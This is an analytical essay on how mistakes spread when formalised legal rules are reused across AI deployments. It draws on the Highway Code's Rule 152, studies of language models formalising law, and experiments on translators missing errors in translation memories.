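# Error propagation when reusable specification fragments are copied across AI deployments

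## What is a reusable specification fragment, and why compare it with a translation memory?

A specification fragment is a self-contained piece of the instructions that govern a machine's behaviour, such as one traffic rule written in logic. Developers of AI systems need these fragments because the laws, policies and social rules their systems should follow are expressed in ordinary language, and a program can apply or check only something more exact. Translating a rule into an exact form takes legal judgement as well as programming, so it makes sense to do it once and store the result for reuse. But if the stored version is subtly wrong, every system that reuses it will contain the same mistake, and the people who copied it may have less reason to look for errors than the person who wrote it.

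Translators have faced a similar problem since the early 1990s, when software that stores their past translations and suggests them for reuse came onto the market. Researchers have studied what happens to mistakes stored in that software, and some of their findings may also apply to rules.

### Rule 152 in two versions

Drivers "should drive slowly and carefully" on residential streets "where there are likely to be pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars", according to Rule 152 of the UK Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales. This rule is a norm, meaning a law, policy or social rule, stated in ordinary language, about what someone must, may or must not do.

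Suppose a manufacturer wants a self-driving car to follow it. The car needs a formalisation, meaning a version of the norm precise enough for a machine to apply or check. (The word also covers the work of producing one.) Qiu, Lu and Schafer (2024), in *Formalisation Memories*, use Rule 152 to show how a faithful-looking formalisation can go wrong. In a simplified form of their logic, let P stand for "there are pedestrians", C for "there are cyclists", K for "there are parked cars" and S for "the driver must go slowly". The word-for-word rendering is then

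(P AND C AND K) → S

where the arrow means "if … then". The version that the drafters presumably intended is

(P OR C OR K) → S

where any one of the three, or any combination, is enough.

Suppose the car is beside a school where children are walking between parked cars and there is no cyclist, so P and K are true and C is false. The AND version doesn't require the car to slow down, because all three parts must be true. The OR version does, because one true part is enough. Three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways. The OR version requires slow driving in seven of them and the AND version in one, so the two conflict in six.

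Qiu and colleagues describe the literal version as permission to speed near the school. Strictly speaking, a conditional rule gives no instruction when its condition is false, and other rules, such as the speed limit, still apply. The missing instruction becomes permission only if the car's software allows whatever no rule forbids, which is an easy default to build in.

The mistake need not come from carelessness, because "and" occurs twice in the main sentence of Rule 152 with different meanings. In "slowly and carefully", it requires both. A tool that turned every "and" into a logical AND would interpret how to drive correctly but misread when the rule applies.

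The AND version also has a legal defence. Qiu and colleagues point out that some developers may hesitate to correct the legislator, and that those who keep the literal reading can cite doctrine. A breach of the Code can lead to a fine or a lost licence, so they argue that the rule works like criminal law, where the canons of interpretation resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. This argument is weaker for Rule 152 than they suggest. According to The Highway Code's *Introduction*, the words "MUST" and "MUST NOT" identify the rules whose breach is an offence. Ignoring a "should" rule like this one does not in itself lead to prosecution, although a court may take it as evidence of liability. The argument is still strong enough for two manufacturers to adopt different versions in good faith.

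Both formulas also test whether these road users are present, whereas the official wording covers streets where they are *likely*. With "likely" restored, even the AND version might slow the car beside the school, since cyclists can be likely on a street where none is in view. Under Rules 205 and 206, in the chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, drivers should also keep children's safety in mind and go slowly in residential areas and past parked vehicles. A driver who follows the whole Code therefore slows down by the school however they read Rule 152, but a car whose developers took only the formalised Rule 152 doesn't have these other rules to fall back on.

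Reuse makes it easy to take one rule without its neighbours. Once a developer stores either formula so that another system can use it, the formula is a specification fragment. A specification library is a collection of fragments that developers keep for reuse. A deployment is one AI system in use in a particular setting, with its own users, tools and applicable norms. A taxi fleet in Glasgow and a delivery fleet in Leeds would be two deployments, even if both took Rule 152 from the same library. If the library holds the AND version, both fleets lack the duty to slow down on the same six kinds of street.

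### How a translation memory works

A translation memory (TM) is a database of source segments paired with earlier translations. *Measuring Consistency in Translation Memories* (Moorkens, 2012) traces the idea to a 1966 US report, which described how a terminology bureau of the European Coal and Steel Community used a computer to print the stored sentences closest to a translator's query. *Intelligent Translation Memory Matching and Retrieval with Sentence Encoders* (Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov, 2020) recounts that in the late 1970s Peter Arthern noticed European Commission translators wasting time on passages that someone had already translated, and proposed storing the translations on a computer.

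The tool first cuts a new document into segments, each usually a sentence, a heading or a list item, and then looks up every segment in the memory. *Cross-lingual neural fuzzy matching* (Esplà-Gomis, Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues, 2024) formally describes the memory as a collection of pairs (s, t), where s is a source sentence and t its translation. For a new sentence s′, the tool retrieves the pairs whose s most resembles s′. The translator chooses one and edits its t into t′, an adequate translation of s′.

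If some stored s is identical to s′, the tool reports an exact match, or 100% match. If the closest s is only similar, it reports a fuzzy match with a percentage below 100. Below some threshold, which translators can usually change, it offers nothing and the translator starts from scratch. Most tools count scores between 70% and 95% as fuzzy matches, according to Ranasinghe and colleagues, who could not establish where those figures came from.

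The translator then accepts, edits or discards the suggestion, and the tool saves the source segment and the final translation as a new pair. Whatever the translator let through can then be suggested to the next person. Moorkens notes that clients often pay in full for new translation, in part for editing a fuzzy match, and little or nothing for reviewing an exact one, which leaves hardly any paid time to question an exact match.

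Legal text suits this method because so much of it repeats. Koehn and Senellart (2010), in *Convergence of Translation Memory and Statistical Machine Translation*, looked up 4,107 segments of European Union law in a collection of about 1.2 million. They found an exact match for 1,395, roughly a third, and a match of 70% or better for another 837. The exact matches were short, about ten words on average. Esplà-Gomis and colleagues used a stricter test and found useful suggestions for about a fifth of new sentences. They removed duplicate sentences, searched a smaller memory of about 430,000 pairs, and counted a suggestion as useful only if a translator would have to change less than 40% of it.

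Translation memories remain in use despite machine translation. Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, explain that they have survived because they let translators transparently reuse wording that someone has already validated. Developers now also give stored pairs to language models as examples when the models translate. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that the pairs are also well suited to training such models, since each one is an input with its desired output.

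### What a fuzzy score measures

Vendors typically keep their exact formula to themselves, but most build it on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The version in Koehn and Senellart is

score = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sentence)

with distance and length both counted in words. Their own example compares "The second paragraph of Article 21 is deleted" with a stored sentence about Article 5. One word out of nine differs, counting the full stop as a word, and the score is 1 − 1/9, or 89%.

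Take a shorter sentence. A memory holds "Cyclists may not use this lane" with its French translation. The council changes its mind, and the new text reads "Cyclists may use this lane". One deletion separates the two, and the longer sentence has six words:

score = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83

The tool therefore offers the French translation of a prohibition as an 83% match for a permission, well within the usual range. The problem is worse in longer sentences, because losing one word from a sentence of n words gives a score of 1 − 1/n. A twenty-word sentence whose meaning is reversed this way scores 95%. But "This lane is closed to bicycles", which means much the same as the stored sentence, scores zero because it shares no word with it in the same position and all six words need replacing.

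Other formulas change the score but don't fix the problem. *Translation Memory Retrieval Methods* (2015) uses a variant that divides by the length of the new sentence alone, which gives 80% for the cycle lane example. The experiments in *Augmenting Large Language Model Translators via Translation Memories* (2023) use the same formula as Koehn and Senellart but remove numbers and punctuation first, which makes the sentences about Article 21 and Article 5 identical and raises their score from 89% to 100%.

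The score is still a reasonable measure of what it was built for. Esplà-Gomis and colleagues describe its complement as an estimate of editing effort, and that estimate is fair in the cycle lane example, where a translator who spots the missing "not" has very little to change. The score becomes misleading when someone takes a low estimate of effort to mean a low risk of error.

Ranasinghe and colleagues found a real reversal when they tested Okapi, an edit-distance tool, on European Union texts. For the English "If applicable", it returned the Spanish "No procede", which means "not applicable". Spanish speakers picked this out as one of a handful of examples where a newer method did better, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. The stored source was probably "Not applicable". If so, the match scores only 50% under the word-based formula, and a translator with ordinary settings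 would never have seen it, though they would have seen the cycle-lane sentence.

### The proposal for formalisation memories

Qiu and colleagues propose storing and reusing formalised rules, as translators do with translated sentences in a translation memory. They observe that formalising a law resembles translating it. Both require interpretation, a literal version is often unsuitable, and each choice has normative weight.

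Qiu and colleagues want to solve two coordination problems. One is that different developers, each for good reasons, formalise the same text differently, as with Rule 152. Human drivers cope with such differences because they can see that someone else reads a rule differently and adjust. Qiu and colleagues argue that self-driving cars cannot do this, so mismatched formalisations are likely to cause accidents. They offer no crash data to support this, and cars that predict the movements of other vehicles may cope better than Qiu and colleagues suppose.

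The other problem arises at borders. A German driver soon adapts to British roads, but a car that runs on one set of formal rules cannot simply add a second set that contradicts it. Common standards would solve both problems, but Qiu and colleagues think they are unlikely because states lack the will to harmonise traffic law in enough detail, and standards bodies lack the expertise and resources to prescribe a formal version of every rule as it changes.

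Their alternative is the formalisation memory, a database that pairs pieces of legal text with their formalisations. Developer teams would create and curate their own databases and exchange entries in a common format. For Rule 152, one entry would pair the phrase about pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars with the OR condition. A rival entry would pair it with the AND condition and include the reason, such as the doctrine about ambiguity in criminal law. Participation would be voluntary. Developers could choose either version, but they would know about the other and arguably have a duty to document why they departed from it.

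I doubt the scheme would work without those written reasons. Ordinary translation data often contain several translations of one sentence, and a tool has to pick one. Koehn and Senellart found that picking the most frequent one gave slightly better results than picking at random (79.9 against 78.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation). That is a sensible rule of thumb for phrasing, but for Rule 152 it would give every newcomer whichever version earlier developers had copied most.

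The border problem is harder for a formalisation memory to handle than the Rule 152 problem. Traffic laws in neighbouring countries are often very similar but differ in some small, decisive respect. A fuzzy score is misleading in such cases because a rule from across the border can be a 95% match and still impose the opposite duty. The memory would need to record each entry's jurisdiction, and users would need to check it.

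Exchange between databases may also develop more slowly than the proposal suggests. Qiu and colleagues point to TMX, the format translation tools use to exchange translation memories. An industry group proposed TMX in 1998, but Moorkens records that no tool was certified as fully supporting it until 2003, and that users still complained of poor implementations in 2012. Formalised rules may be harder to exchange, because they are written in many logics with no agreed standard, whereas a translation memory holds only pairs of sentences.

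Qiu and colleagues expect large databases of entries to be unwieldy, so they would group the entries into patterns, which are general solutions to recurring problems. The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who catalogued recurring design problems in buildings and towns, and programmers later adopted it. Rule 152 would become an instance of the pattern "what to do if certain entities are too close to the car". This changes the rule, which is about kinds of street, not distance. A car built on the pattern might brake for a nearby child and then speed up again along the same school street. A faulty pattern also affects more rules than a faulty entry, because developers model other rules on it. Legislative drafters have voiced the same worry about their own templates.

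All of this is still a proposal, with no working database or measurements to support it. The comparison makes sense because in both practices someone makes an interpretive decision once, stores it beside the text that prompted it, and lets others retrieve it when similar text appears. The main difference is that a translation goes to a human reader, who may notice that a sentence makes no sense, while a formalised rule goes to a machine that applies it as written.

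### What developers reuse today

The closest existing equivalents of a formalisation memory are the formal rules in ordinary software. The 2020 blog post *Fighting the Naive Analogy*, by a lawyer and legal-technology researcher, points out that tax programs, government systems and even shop tills already contain encoded legislation. It suggests an open repository where people could share these encodings and link them to authoritative sources. Such links matter because anyone can look up the text that a formalised legal norm is meant to match, whereas a formula deep inside a payroll program may no longer be traceable to the clause it implements. Other formal rules express a company's own policy and have no statute behind them.

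Agent skills are a looser kind of fragment. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and a skill is a reusable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that it loads for a particular task. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the central file, SKILL.md, as a mixture of metadata, plain-language guidance and code. People often copy these files, which usually carry no version history or record of origin. A skill mostly explains how to do something, such as reviewing code, rather than what the law requires. Its prose also has no fixed logical meaning. If someone had copied the wording of Rule 152 into a skill, the model would have to choose between AND and OR each time it read the sentence, and might well choose correctly.

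The same goes for rule files, such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions that an agent reads when it starts work. Their authority comes from whoever runs the project. An instruction like "never edit the production database" can be right for one team and useless to another, and there is no official text to check a copy against.

Stored safety checks behave more like formal rules, because a program runs them the same way every time. A check might block any command that deletes files outside a given folder. But it usually reflects a developer's judgement about what is dangerous and tests for a visible sign of it, such as a particular command, so it can work exactly as written and still miss another command with the same effect.

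## How does a mistake get into a stored rule?

A stored rule can be wrong in three ways. It can be wrong from the start, because the person or program that formalised it misread the norm or wrote something they didn't intend. If the drafters of Rule 152 meant "or", the AND version is this kind of mistake. A rule can also be right where its author used it but wrong elsewhere, because the stored copy has lost the surrounding facts that made it correct, which is called context loss. Finally, a stale rule is one that was once right but is now out of date.

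Each kind of error has to be found in a different way. Comparing a rule with the norm it came from can reveal a mistake that was there from the start. It won't reveal context loss, because the rule still matches the norm and is wrong only for its new setting. It reveals a stale rule only if the norm has changed and the checker uses the current text. If only the system has changed, the rule will still match the norm.

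Many mistakes never reach a library because they crash the program and its author has to fix them. A silent error, in which a rule runs without crashing and looks plausible but does not mean what the norm means, is more likely to get through. Silent errors are also hard to tell apart from deliberate choices, because most norms leave something for the person formalising them to decide.

### Two readings of the same traffic rules

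Around 2022, two companies tried to find out how much traffic rules leave open to interpretation. Motional operates self-driving cars in Nevada, and Kontrol makes software that checks whether a car obeys traffic law. A team from each company formalised the same two Nevada rules without consulting the other team. The rule on yielding at intersections depends heavily on judgement. The rule on turn signals looked easier to formalise because it specifies distances.

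Both teams filled in the same template. Under "intent" they described the purpose of the rule and its legal source, under "scope" the conditions in which it applies, and under "formulation" a logical statement that is true when the car complies. For a speed limit, the intent would be to obey the posted maximum, the scope would be any road that has one, and the formulation would be

v(t) ≤ v_max(t) at all times t

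where v is the car's speed and v_max the posted limit.

The Motional and Kontrol teams used much the same mathematics for distance and time but disagreed about what the traffic rules required. Motional's team looked for the purpose of each rule and wrote a version that satisfied both the purpose and the wording, which made its rules broader and stricter than the text. Kontrol's team wrote narrow, specific rules that stayed as close to the text as possible, and assumed that other traffic rules covered whatever the text left out.

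The turn-signal rule shows the difference best. Nevada drivers must signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and at least the last 300 feet elsewhere. The rule sets no maximum, though one would be sensible, since a driver who signals half a mile early misleads people at every side road on the way. Motional's team took a maximum from other sources and included it in the formal rule, while Kontrol's team left it out, assuming that some other rule supplied it. A car that signals for too long before a rural turn therefore breaks Motional's version but complies with Kontrol's.

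The law on yielding doesn't define its central term, so whoever formalises it has to decide how much of the intersection two cars cannot occupy at once. If it is the whole intersection, the second car must wait until the first has left. If it is only the area where their paths cross, the second car can enter sooner. The same manoeuvre may therefore break one version of the rule but not the other.

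Both teams made defensible interpretive choices in the turn-signal rule, but problems arise when someone stores the formula without the reasons for those choices. A developer who retrieves Motional's version sees three distances that look equally official, although the legislature wrote only two, and would copy all three if they reused the rule for another state. Kontrol's version has no maximum, and a developer who retrieves it cannot tell whether the law sets none, the team forgot it, or the team expected another rule to provide it. The template has a place for the legal source, but a single source for the whole rule wouldn't show that one number came from somewhere else.

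Some choices had more to do with engineering than with law. Kontrol's main aim was to check cars while they were driving, when the software may have data from only a short stretch of the journey, so it is hard to confirm that a signal stayed on for 300 feet. Someone who reused a rule written around that limit to analyse complete recordings would inherit a restriction they didn't need.

A formal rule can be faulty even when it represents the law faithfully, because the law itself may be faulty. A car that turns onto a very short block cannot signal for the 100 feet Nevada requires before the next turn. Nevada also forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left, which on one reading conflicts with the 300 feet of signalling required outside built-up areas. Human drivers do something sensible in these cases and nobody minds, but under a formal rule their driving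 counts as a violation.

With two teams and two rules, the experiment cannot show how often such differences arise. The companies were also reporting on their own work, and they published a list of points where readings can diverge, not a full comparison of their formulas. They explained, reasonably, that two interpretations were unlikely to represent the range a larger group would produce.

### Code that ran and obliged the wrong people

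Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes asking GPT-4 to translate four English statements into formal rules in Wolfram Language, a programming language suited to symbolic reasoning. Wiles ran the code, told the model about any errors, and accepted each rule once it seemed correct. Three of the four rules were plainly wrong, but Wiles noticed only while preparing the paper.

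The paper appeared in August 2026, but the trial used a model version from 11 January 2024, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now. It is more useful as a record of how a wrong rule gets past a reviewer who is trying to find mistakes.

One of the statements was that if a manager must perform some action, the manager's secretary must write it in the manager's agenda. Let M(x) stand for "x is a manager", O(x, a) for "x must do a", and W(s, a) for "x's secretary s must write down a". The rule should be

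M(x) AND O(x, a) → W(s, a)

GPT-4 wrote a list of three actions that managers had to perform: attending a meeting, reviewing reports and conducting an evaluation. It then wrote a function that took a person and an action and was supposed to report whether that person had to perform it. But the function checked only whether the action was on the list and ignored the person. GPT-4 had also written a function for labelling people as managers, and no other part of the program used it. With L(a) for "a is on the list", the program actually applied

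L(a) → W(s, a)

so anyone at all could trigger the secretary's duty.

The program came with three tests. In one, John had to attend a meeting, and the program correctly gave his secretary a duty to record it. In another, Mike had to sign documents, which was not on the list, and the program correctly found no duty. In the last, Dave had to review reports. In a comment beside this test, GPT-4 had written that Dave's secretary, Laura, should have no duty because Dave was not a manager, but the program gave her one. Neither GPT-4 nor Wiles caught the error, although this was the third version of the code and the result was next to the comment it contradicted.

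The other two errors were just as hard to notice. For a rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room, the checking function returned "true" for everybody. Three of the four test cases did have to leave, so the results looked mostly right. For a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, GPT-4 used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would be measured as zero kilometres away.

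Mistakes that were easy to notice caused less trouble. In a warm-up example, GPT-4 called a function that didn't exist, which anyone would discover on running the code. Wiles also made mistakes in tests for a separate example about a robot guard dog. Those tests reported failures when the rules were correct, which wastes time but makes someone check.

Four statements, one session and one judge are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show what a faulty library entry might look like. If Wiles had stored the secretary rule that day, the entry would have had readable code, three tests and its author's approval.

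### When "no" has several meanings

Some sentences are easy to get wrong because the same word can mean different things in ordinary language and in logic. Bianca Steffes and Diogo Sasdelli tested one such case in a paper in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025). They wrote four short dialogues in which one speaker proposes an "if … then" statement and another rejects it. They then asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist, a specialised translator built on GPT-4o, to translate the dialogues into logic.

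In one dialogue, a defence lawyer asks whether being at the crime scene implies guilt, and the judge answers no. Let P stand for "the client was at the scene" and Q for "the client is guilty". The obvious formalisation of the judge's answer is

NOT (P → Q)

In standard logic, however, an "if … then" statement is false in only one situation, when the first part is true and the second false. The formula is therefore equivalent to

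P AND NOT Q

which means that the client was at the scene and is innocent. The judge meant only that presence doesn't prove guilt, and has accidentally acquitted the client.

"No" works differently in the other dialogues. When Bob asks whether Eve will be happy if he writes a poem, and the answer is no because Eve hates poems, "no" means P → NOT Q, or that if Bob writes a poem, Eve will be unhappy. When someone asks whether Tweety must be able to fly because Tweety is a bird, and the answer is no because Tweety is a penguin, the obvious formula is right, since Tweety is a bird and cannot fly. The fourth dialogue, about an egg-laying platypus, has the same form as the penguin one.

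Each system received every dialogue twice, once with a plain request for formulas and once with an added instruction to take care over negated implications. The plain request produced 4 correct answers out of 12, and the longer one produced 8. No system answered the courtroom dialogue correctly with either request. GPT-5 and LogicLinguist explained in words that the judge's answer didn't amount to the obvious formula but then gave that formula, so a library that stored only the formula would lose the warning.

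The courtroom result is open to dispute. The lawyer restates the claim in nearly logical terms and the judge agrees, so the literal formula has some support in the text. Steffes and Sasdelli themselves suggest that it may be right not to formalise the claim at all, or to use a formula that is true whatever the facts. But real norms do contain this construction. Under the Highway Code, for example, ignoring a "should" rule does not in itself lead to prosecution. The obvious translation into logic would mean that the driver has ignored the rule and will not face prosecution.

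### People make these mistakes too

Estimates of human accuracy vary widely with the way people work. For *Explainability by design* (2025), Cristani, Governatori and colleagues trained 30 people, mostly jurists, to write Italian law in a formal logic designed for rules with exceptions. They kept the 14 who completed a trial task correctly and had each formalise seven legal texts, which took about two hours a page. The participants corrected one another's work, and other experts then ran the rules on test scenarios. On average, 6% of the scenarios gave wrong results, and the researchers concluded that legal coding is reliable.

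That figure describes selected people whose work had already been corrected once. The same people also translated the scenarios' facts into logic, and Cristani and colleagues expect the error rate to rise if outsiders do this. Library users are outsiders in this sense. For example, one participant's homicide rule increased the penalty when a condition named "poisonous_means" was true. If a new user's system recorded only that somebody had bought arsenic, the condition would never become true and the heavier penalty would not apply, even though the rule itself contained no error.

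What counts as an error is also not always clear. In the poisoning scenario, a man kills his brother after years of mistreatment. The coded rules gave life imprisonment because the killer used poison and planned the crime. One participant objected that the mistreatment amounted to provocation, which reduces the penalty. A score of 94% on such scenarios therefore depends on who decided the correct legal answers.

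Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, found much worse results under conditions closer to ordinary software development. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that would tell the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even when a legal expert had helped, and they tended to make the law harsher than it is. Participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools.

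All the participants, including the legal experts, were students, and experienced practitioners might do better. But the study undermines the common assumption that adding a lawyer to the team is enough. Escher and colleagues trace many of the failures to communication, because the programmers and lawyers reasoned about the statute in different ways and had no good method for combining their approaches. A note in a library that a legal expert worked on a rule would therefore be weak evidence that the rule is right.

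### How accurate are rules written by newer models?

Recent models still make mistakes that stop rules from running, and fixing those mistakes doesn't make the rules correct. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports a test in which language models turned legal reasoning problems into code for Z3, a program that solves logical formulas. So much of the code failed that the researchers returned it to the models with the error messages for repair, which some models did far better than others. After repair, all the programs from Claude, Anthropic's model, ran, which the researchers attributed to its greater exposure to Z3 code, but 25.5% of its classifications were still wrong.

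*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026), the largest test against rules in real use, used 95 sets of rules from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. GPT-5.1 wrote its own version of each set from the legal text and the inputs and outputs the set should have. Graus could run 58 of the sets on every relevant combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, the new rules agreed with the official ones 51% to 53% of the time.

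For rules with a yes-or-no answer, the average was about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The results varied widely, though. Graus generated each set five times, and in the best of the five attempts, 19 of the 58 matched the official rules completely. A developer without an official version to compare against wouldn't know which attempt that was. The test was also severe, because rare combinations of facts counted as much as common ones, the model ran without step-by-step reasoning, and many of the official rule sets contained a placeholder input that the model could hardly have guessed how to use.

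Graus also found that a rule's structural similarity to the official version doesn't reliably indicate its accuracy. GPT-5.1's rules on wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 for structural similarity, where 1 is identical, but agreed with the official rules on only 30% of cases. Its rules on alarm systems had two decision steps instead of nine, yet agreed with the official rules on every case.

This may explain why other evaluations look more encouraging. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports high correctness scores for GPT-4o on 13 US state data breach laws. Those scores reflect how often the code compiled and how well it captured labelled features of the legal text, so a rule can score well on both and still decide cases wrongly.

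Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, studied errors in rules drawn from the EU's data protection law. They found that most errors came from choices about how to represent the law, and few from faulty logic. For instance, a model might turn a procedural step into a condition for having a right. The rule would then be logically sound but misstate the law, because people who haven't yet completed the step would appear to have no right.

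The checking process used by Nguyen and colleagues could let a legally inaccurate rule through to human review. Four AI reviewers each score a draft out of 100, one of them for legal accuracy, and the draft advances if the average exceeds 70. A draft that scored 20 for legal accuracy and 90 from each of the other three reviewers would advance with an average of 72.5. Nguyen and colleagues rely on human reviewers to catch the remaining mistakes, so a library that skipped human review would lose its main protection against this kind of mistake.

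Where there is no official version, researchers can at least check whether models agree with each other. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models formalise ten provisions of EU law and searched for combinations of facts on which any two versions gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination, counting even those unlikely to occur in practice. The models saw only the provision, without the guidance or case law a lawyer would consult.

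Some of the disagreements came from interpretive choices. Eight models split over whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that police would use to categorise people by race from biometric data. Four read the law enforcement clause as a separate exception, while the other four applied it only to lawfully acquired data. Published commentary on the Act contains a similar dispute.

Others were errors. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms they had no chance to negotiate. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treated a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and couldn't prove that negotiation took place. Vernie and Grabmair say either condition is enough, so this is the same mistake as in Rule 152, using AND instead of OR, in a different law. In their example, a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries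 to €500. Kimi's version lets the clause stand because nobody drafted it beforehand.

They found this error because other models had got the point right. Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, also made the same mistake as each other about this provision. Both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of an unnegotiated term, when the law gives it only as one case in which a term automatically counts as unnegotiated. Comparing those two versions would not have revealed this mistake.

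## Do people notice when a stored answer is wrong?

Anyone who retrieves a faulty rule from a library has a chance to catch the mistake. Translators who reuse stored sentences have had the same chance for decades, and a few small experiments have looked at how often they catch the errors.

Lynne Bowker ran one of the earliest studies, a pilot published in 2005 as *Productivity vs Quality?*. Student translators had 40 minutes to translate a text. One group worked without a translation memory, one had a good memory, and one had a memory in which Bowker had planted mistakes. Ford (2016) reports in *Can you trust a TM?* that both groups with a memory worked faster than the group without one, but the students with the faulty memory missed some of the planted mistakes and produced worse translations. The students without a memory were slow but translated relatively well. Having two groups with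 memories made it possible to separate the effect of using a memory, which was faster work, from the effect of errors in it, which was lower quality.

Carlota Ribas López tried something similar with professionals in *Translation Memories as vehicles for error propagation* (2007). She planted three types of error in a translation memory, hired four translators with more than three years' experience each, and told them that the memory would be used for future work. They missed some of the errors, which remained in the memories they sent back. Only one translator reported a problem with the memory. The type of error made no clear difference to whether it survived, and an earlier round with students was inconclusive. Four people are too few to estimate a rate, but the lack of reports matters for a shared library because its maintainers depend on users to report errors.

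### Ford's false exact matches

Ford repeated the faulty-memory part of Bowker's pilot with far more people. She needed mistakes in 14 languages, and writing convincing ones in each would have been difficult, so she altered the English instead. She began with a Microsoft web page about Office subscriptions that already existed in all 14 languages. She deleted "not" from the English phrase "are not automatically updated" and paired the altered English with the original translations, which still included the "not". She also put the altered English into the text for translation, so the tool found an identical sentence in the memory and reported a 100% match, with a translation that meant the opposite.

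Christensen and Schjoldager (2010) point out in *Translation-Memory (TM) Research* that translation-memory tools are designed to match sentences without regard to meaning or context. A match score of 100% therefore means only that someone has translated the sentence before.

The text had 14 sentences and 217 words. Ford analysed 60 translations by master's students at University College London and 15 by 30 professional translators in Saudi Arabia, who worked in pairs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the translators did what they should have done.

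| What the memory offered | Sentences | Correct response | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exact match | 4 | Leave it alone | 72% | 97% |
| False exact match | 5 | Correct it | 60% | 40% |
| Fuzzy match | 3 | Edit it | 53% | 76% |
| Nothing | 2 | Translate it | 100% | 80% |

Ford describes these figures as shares of translators, but 76% and 97% cannot be shares of 15 pairs. They fit shares of individual sentences (34 of 45 and 58 of 60), so 40% is best understood as the chance that a pair corrected any one false match.

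Blind trust in the 100% label can't explain the students' results. It should have made people do worse on false exact matches than on fuzzy ones, where the score shows that something differs. The professionals did do worse on the exact matches, but the students did slightly better on them, even though their software displayed the differences in the fuzzy matches. The students left 47% of the fuzzy matches uncorrected.

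The professionals' low score on false matches may also reflect reluctance to change stored translations more than failure to notice errors. They changed 3% of the correct exact matches, whereas the students changed 28%, usually to improve the wording. Someone who reads closely enough to improve a sentence is also more likely to see that it is wrong. When Ford asked some of the professionals about the false matches, they said they had noticed the differences but left them. Ford couldn't tell whether this was true or they were saving face. Others told her that the quality of their work didn't matter, because this was a training session and she would delete the files anyway. Three of the 15 pairs did not translate the two sentences that had no match in the memory.

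The comparison between students and professionals is weak. The professionals had up to 30 years' experience of translating but had learned to use a translation memory only the day before. They used different software from the students, translated only into Arabic, and thought they were doing a revision exercise. Ford had no group working without a translation memory, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes the same people would have made unaided. She reports no significance test and describes the sample as too small for one to mean much.

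The experiment may also overstate how alert translators are at work. Five of the nine exact matches were false, which would make a real translation memory useless. A translator who notices one bad match has reason to suspect the next, unlike one who has just accepted 200 good ones.

### Suggestions of unknown origin

In *Productivity and quality in MT post-editing*, Guerberof hid both the score and the origin of each suggestion, so translators could not defer to a high percentage. Eight professionals translated 791 words of software help text from English into Spanish. They had no suggestion for about a third of the text, machine translation for another third, and fuzzy matches scoring between 80% and 90% for the rest.

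The finished translations contained 27 errors in the text the translators wrote from scratch, 34 in the machine-translated text and 65 in the text from the memory. All eight translators made more errors in the text from the memory than in either other part.

The memory text started with fewer problems than the machine translation, 22 compared with 27. Five of the 22 were mistakes by earlier translators, and the other 17 were places where the new English differed from the stored English and the Spanish needed to change. Across eight translators, that makes 176 chances to fix a problem in the memory text and 216 in the machine translation. If every error in the finished texts was an original problem that a translator missed, the translators missed 37% of the problems in the memory text and 16% of those in the machine translation. The true shares are probably lower, since translators also add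 errors of their own.

Over half of the errors in the memory text were errors of accuracy, meaning the translation left something out, added something or otherwise failed to match the English. Translators would make such errors if they found the Spanish suggestion sensible and didn't compare it closely with the English. Suggestions also prevented some misreadings of the English. Translators misunderstood it ten times when they worked from scratch, eight times with the memory and only twice with machine translation.

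The memory led to extra errors and saved little time. The median speed was 10.6 words a minute with fuzzy matches and 9.7 without any suggestion. The more experienced half of the group worked faster but left almost as many errors in the memory text, an average of 8 each compared with 8.25 for the less experienced half.

The pilot was small, and the software did not let translators go back to revise their work, as they normally would. It also did not show them how the stored English differed from the new English, as most memory tools do. Teixeira (2014) later tested ten professionals with and without this kind of information. Guerberof Arenas's own journal article about the pilot, *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories*, adds that the translators worked unpaid and that she classified all the errors herself.

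Other studies make it harder to conclude that suggestions always lower quality. In a doctoral thesis, Guerberof Arenas (2012) discusses a larger test at the software company Autodesk, in which twelve professionals processed nearly 145,000 words in four languages. Autodesk's reviewers found more errors in text that people had translated from scratch than in machine translation that they had corrected. Autodesk had trained the system on large collections of its own carefully checked translations, so the suggestions were probably already good. Whether suggestions help or harm depends heavily on how often they are right.

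### Why people let mistakes through

Guerberof thinks fluency is the main reason for her result. Of the 27 errors in the machine translation, 25 were language errors such as wrong word order and bad agreement, which any Spanish speaker would notice without looking at the English. The memory held human translations, which sounded natural even when they no longer matched the source.

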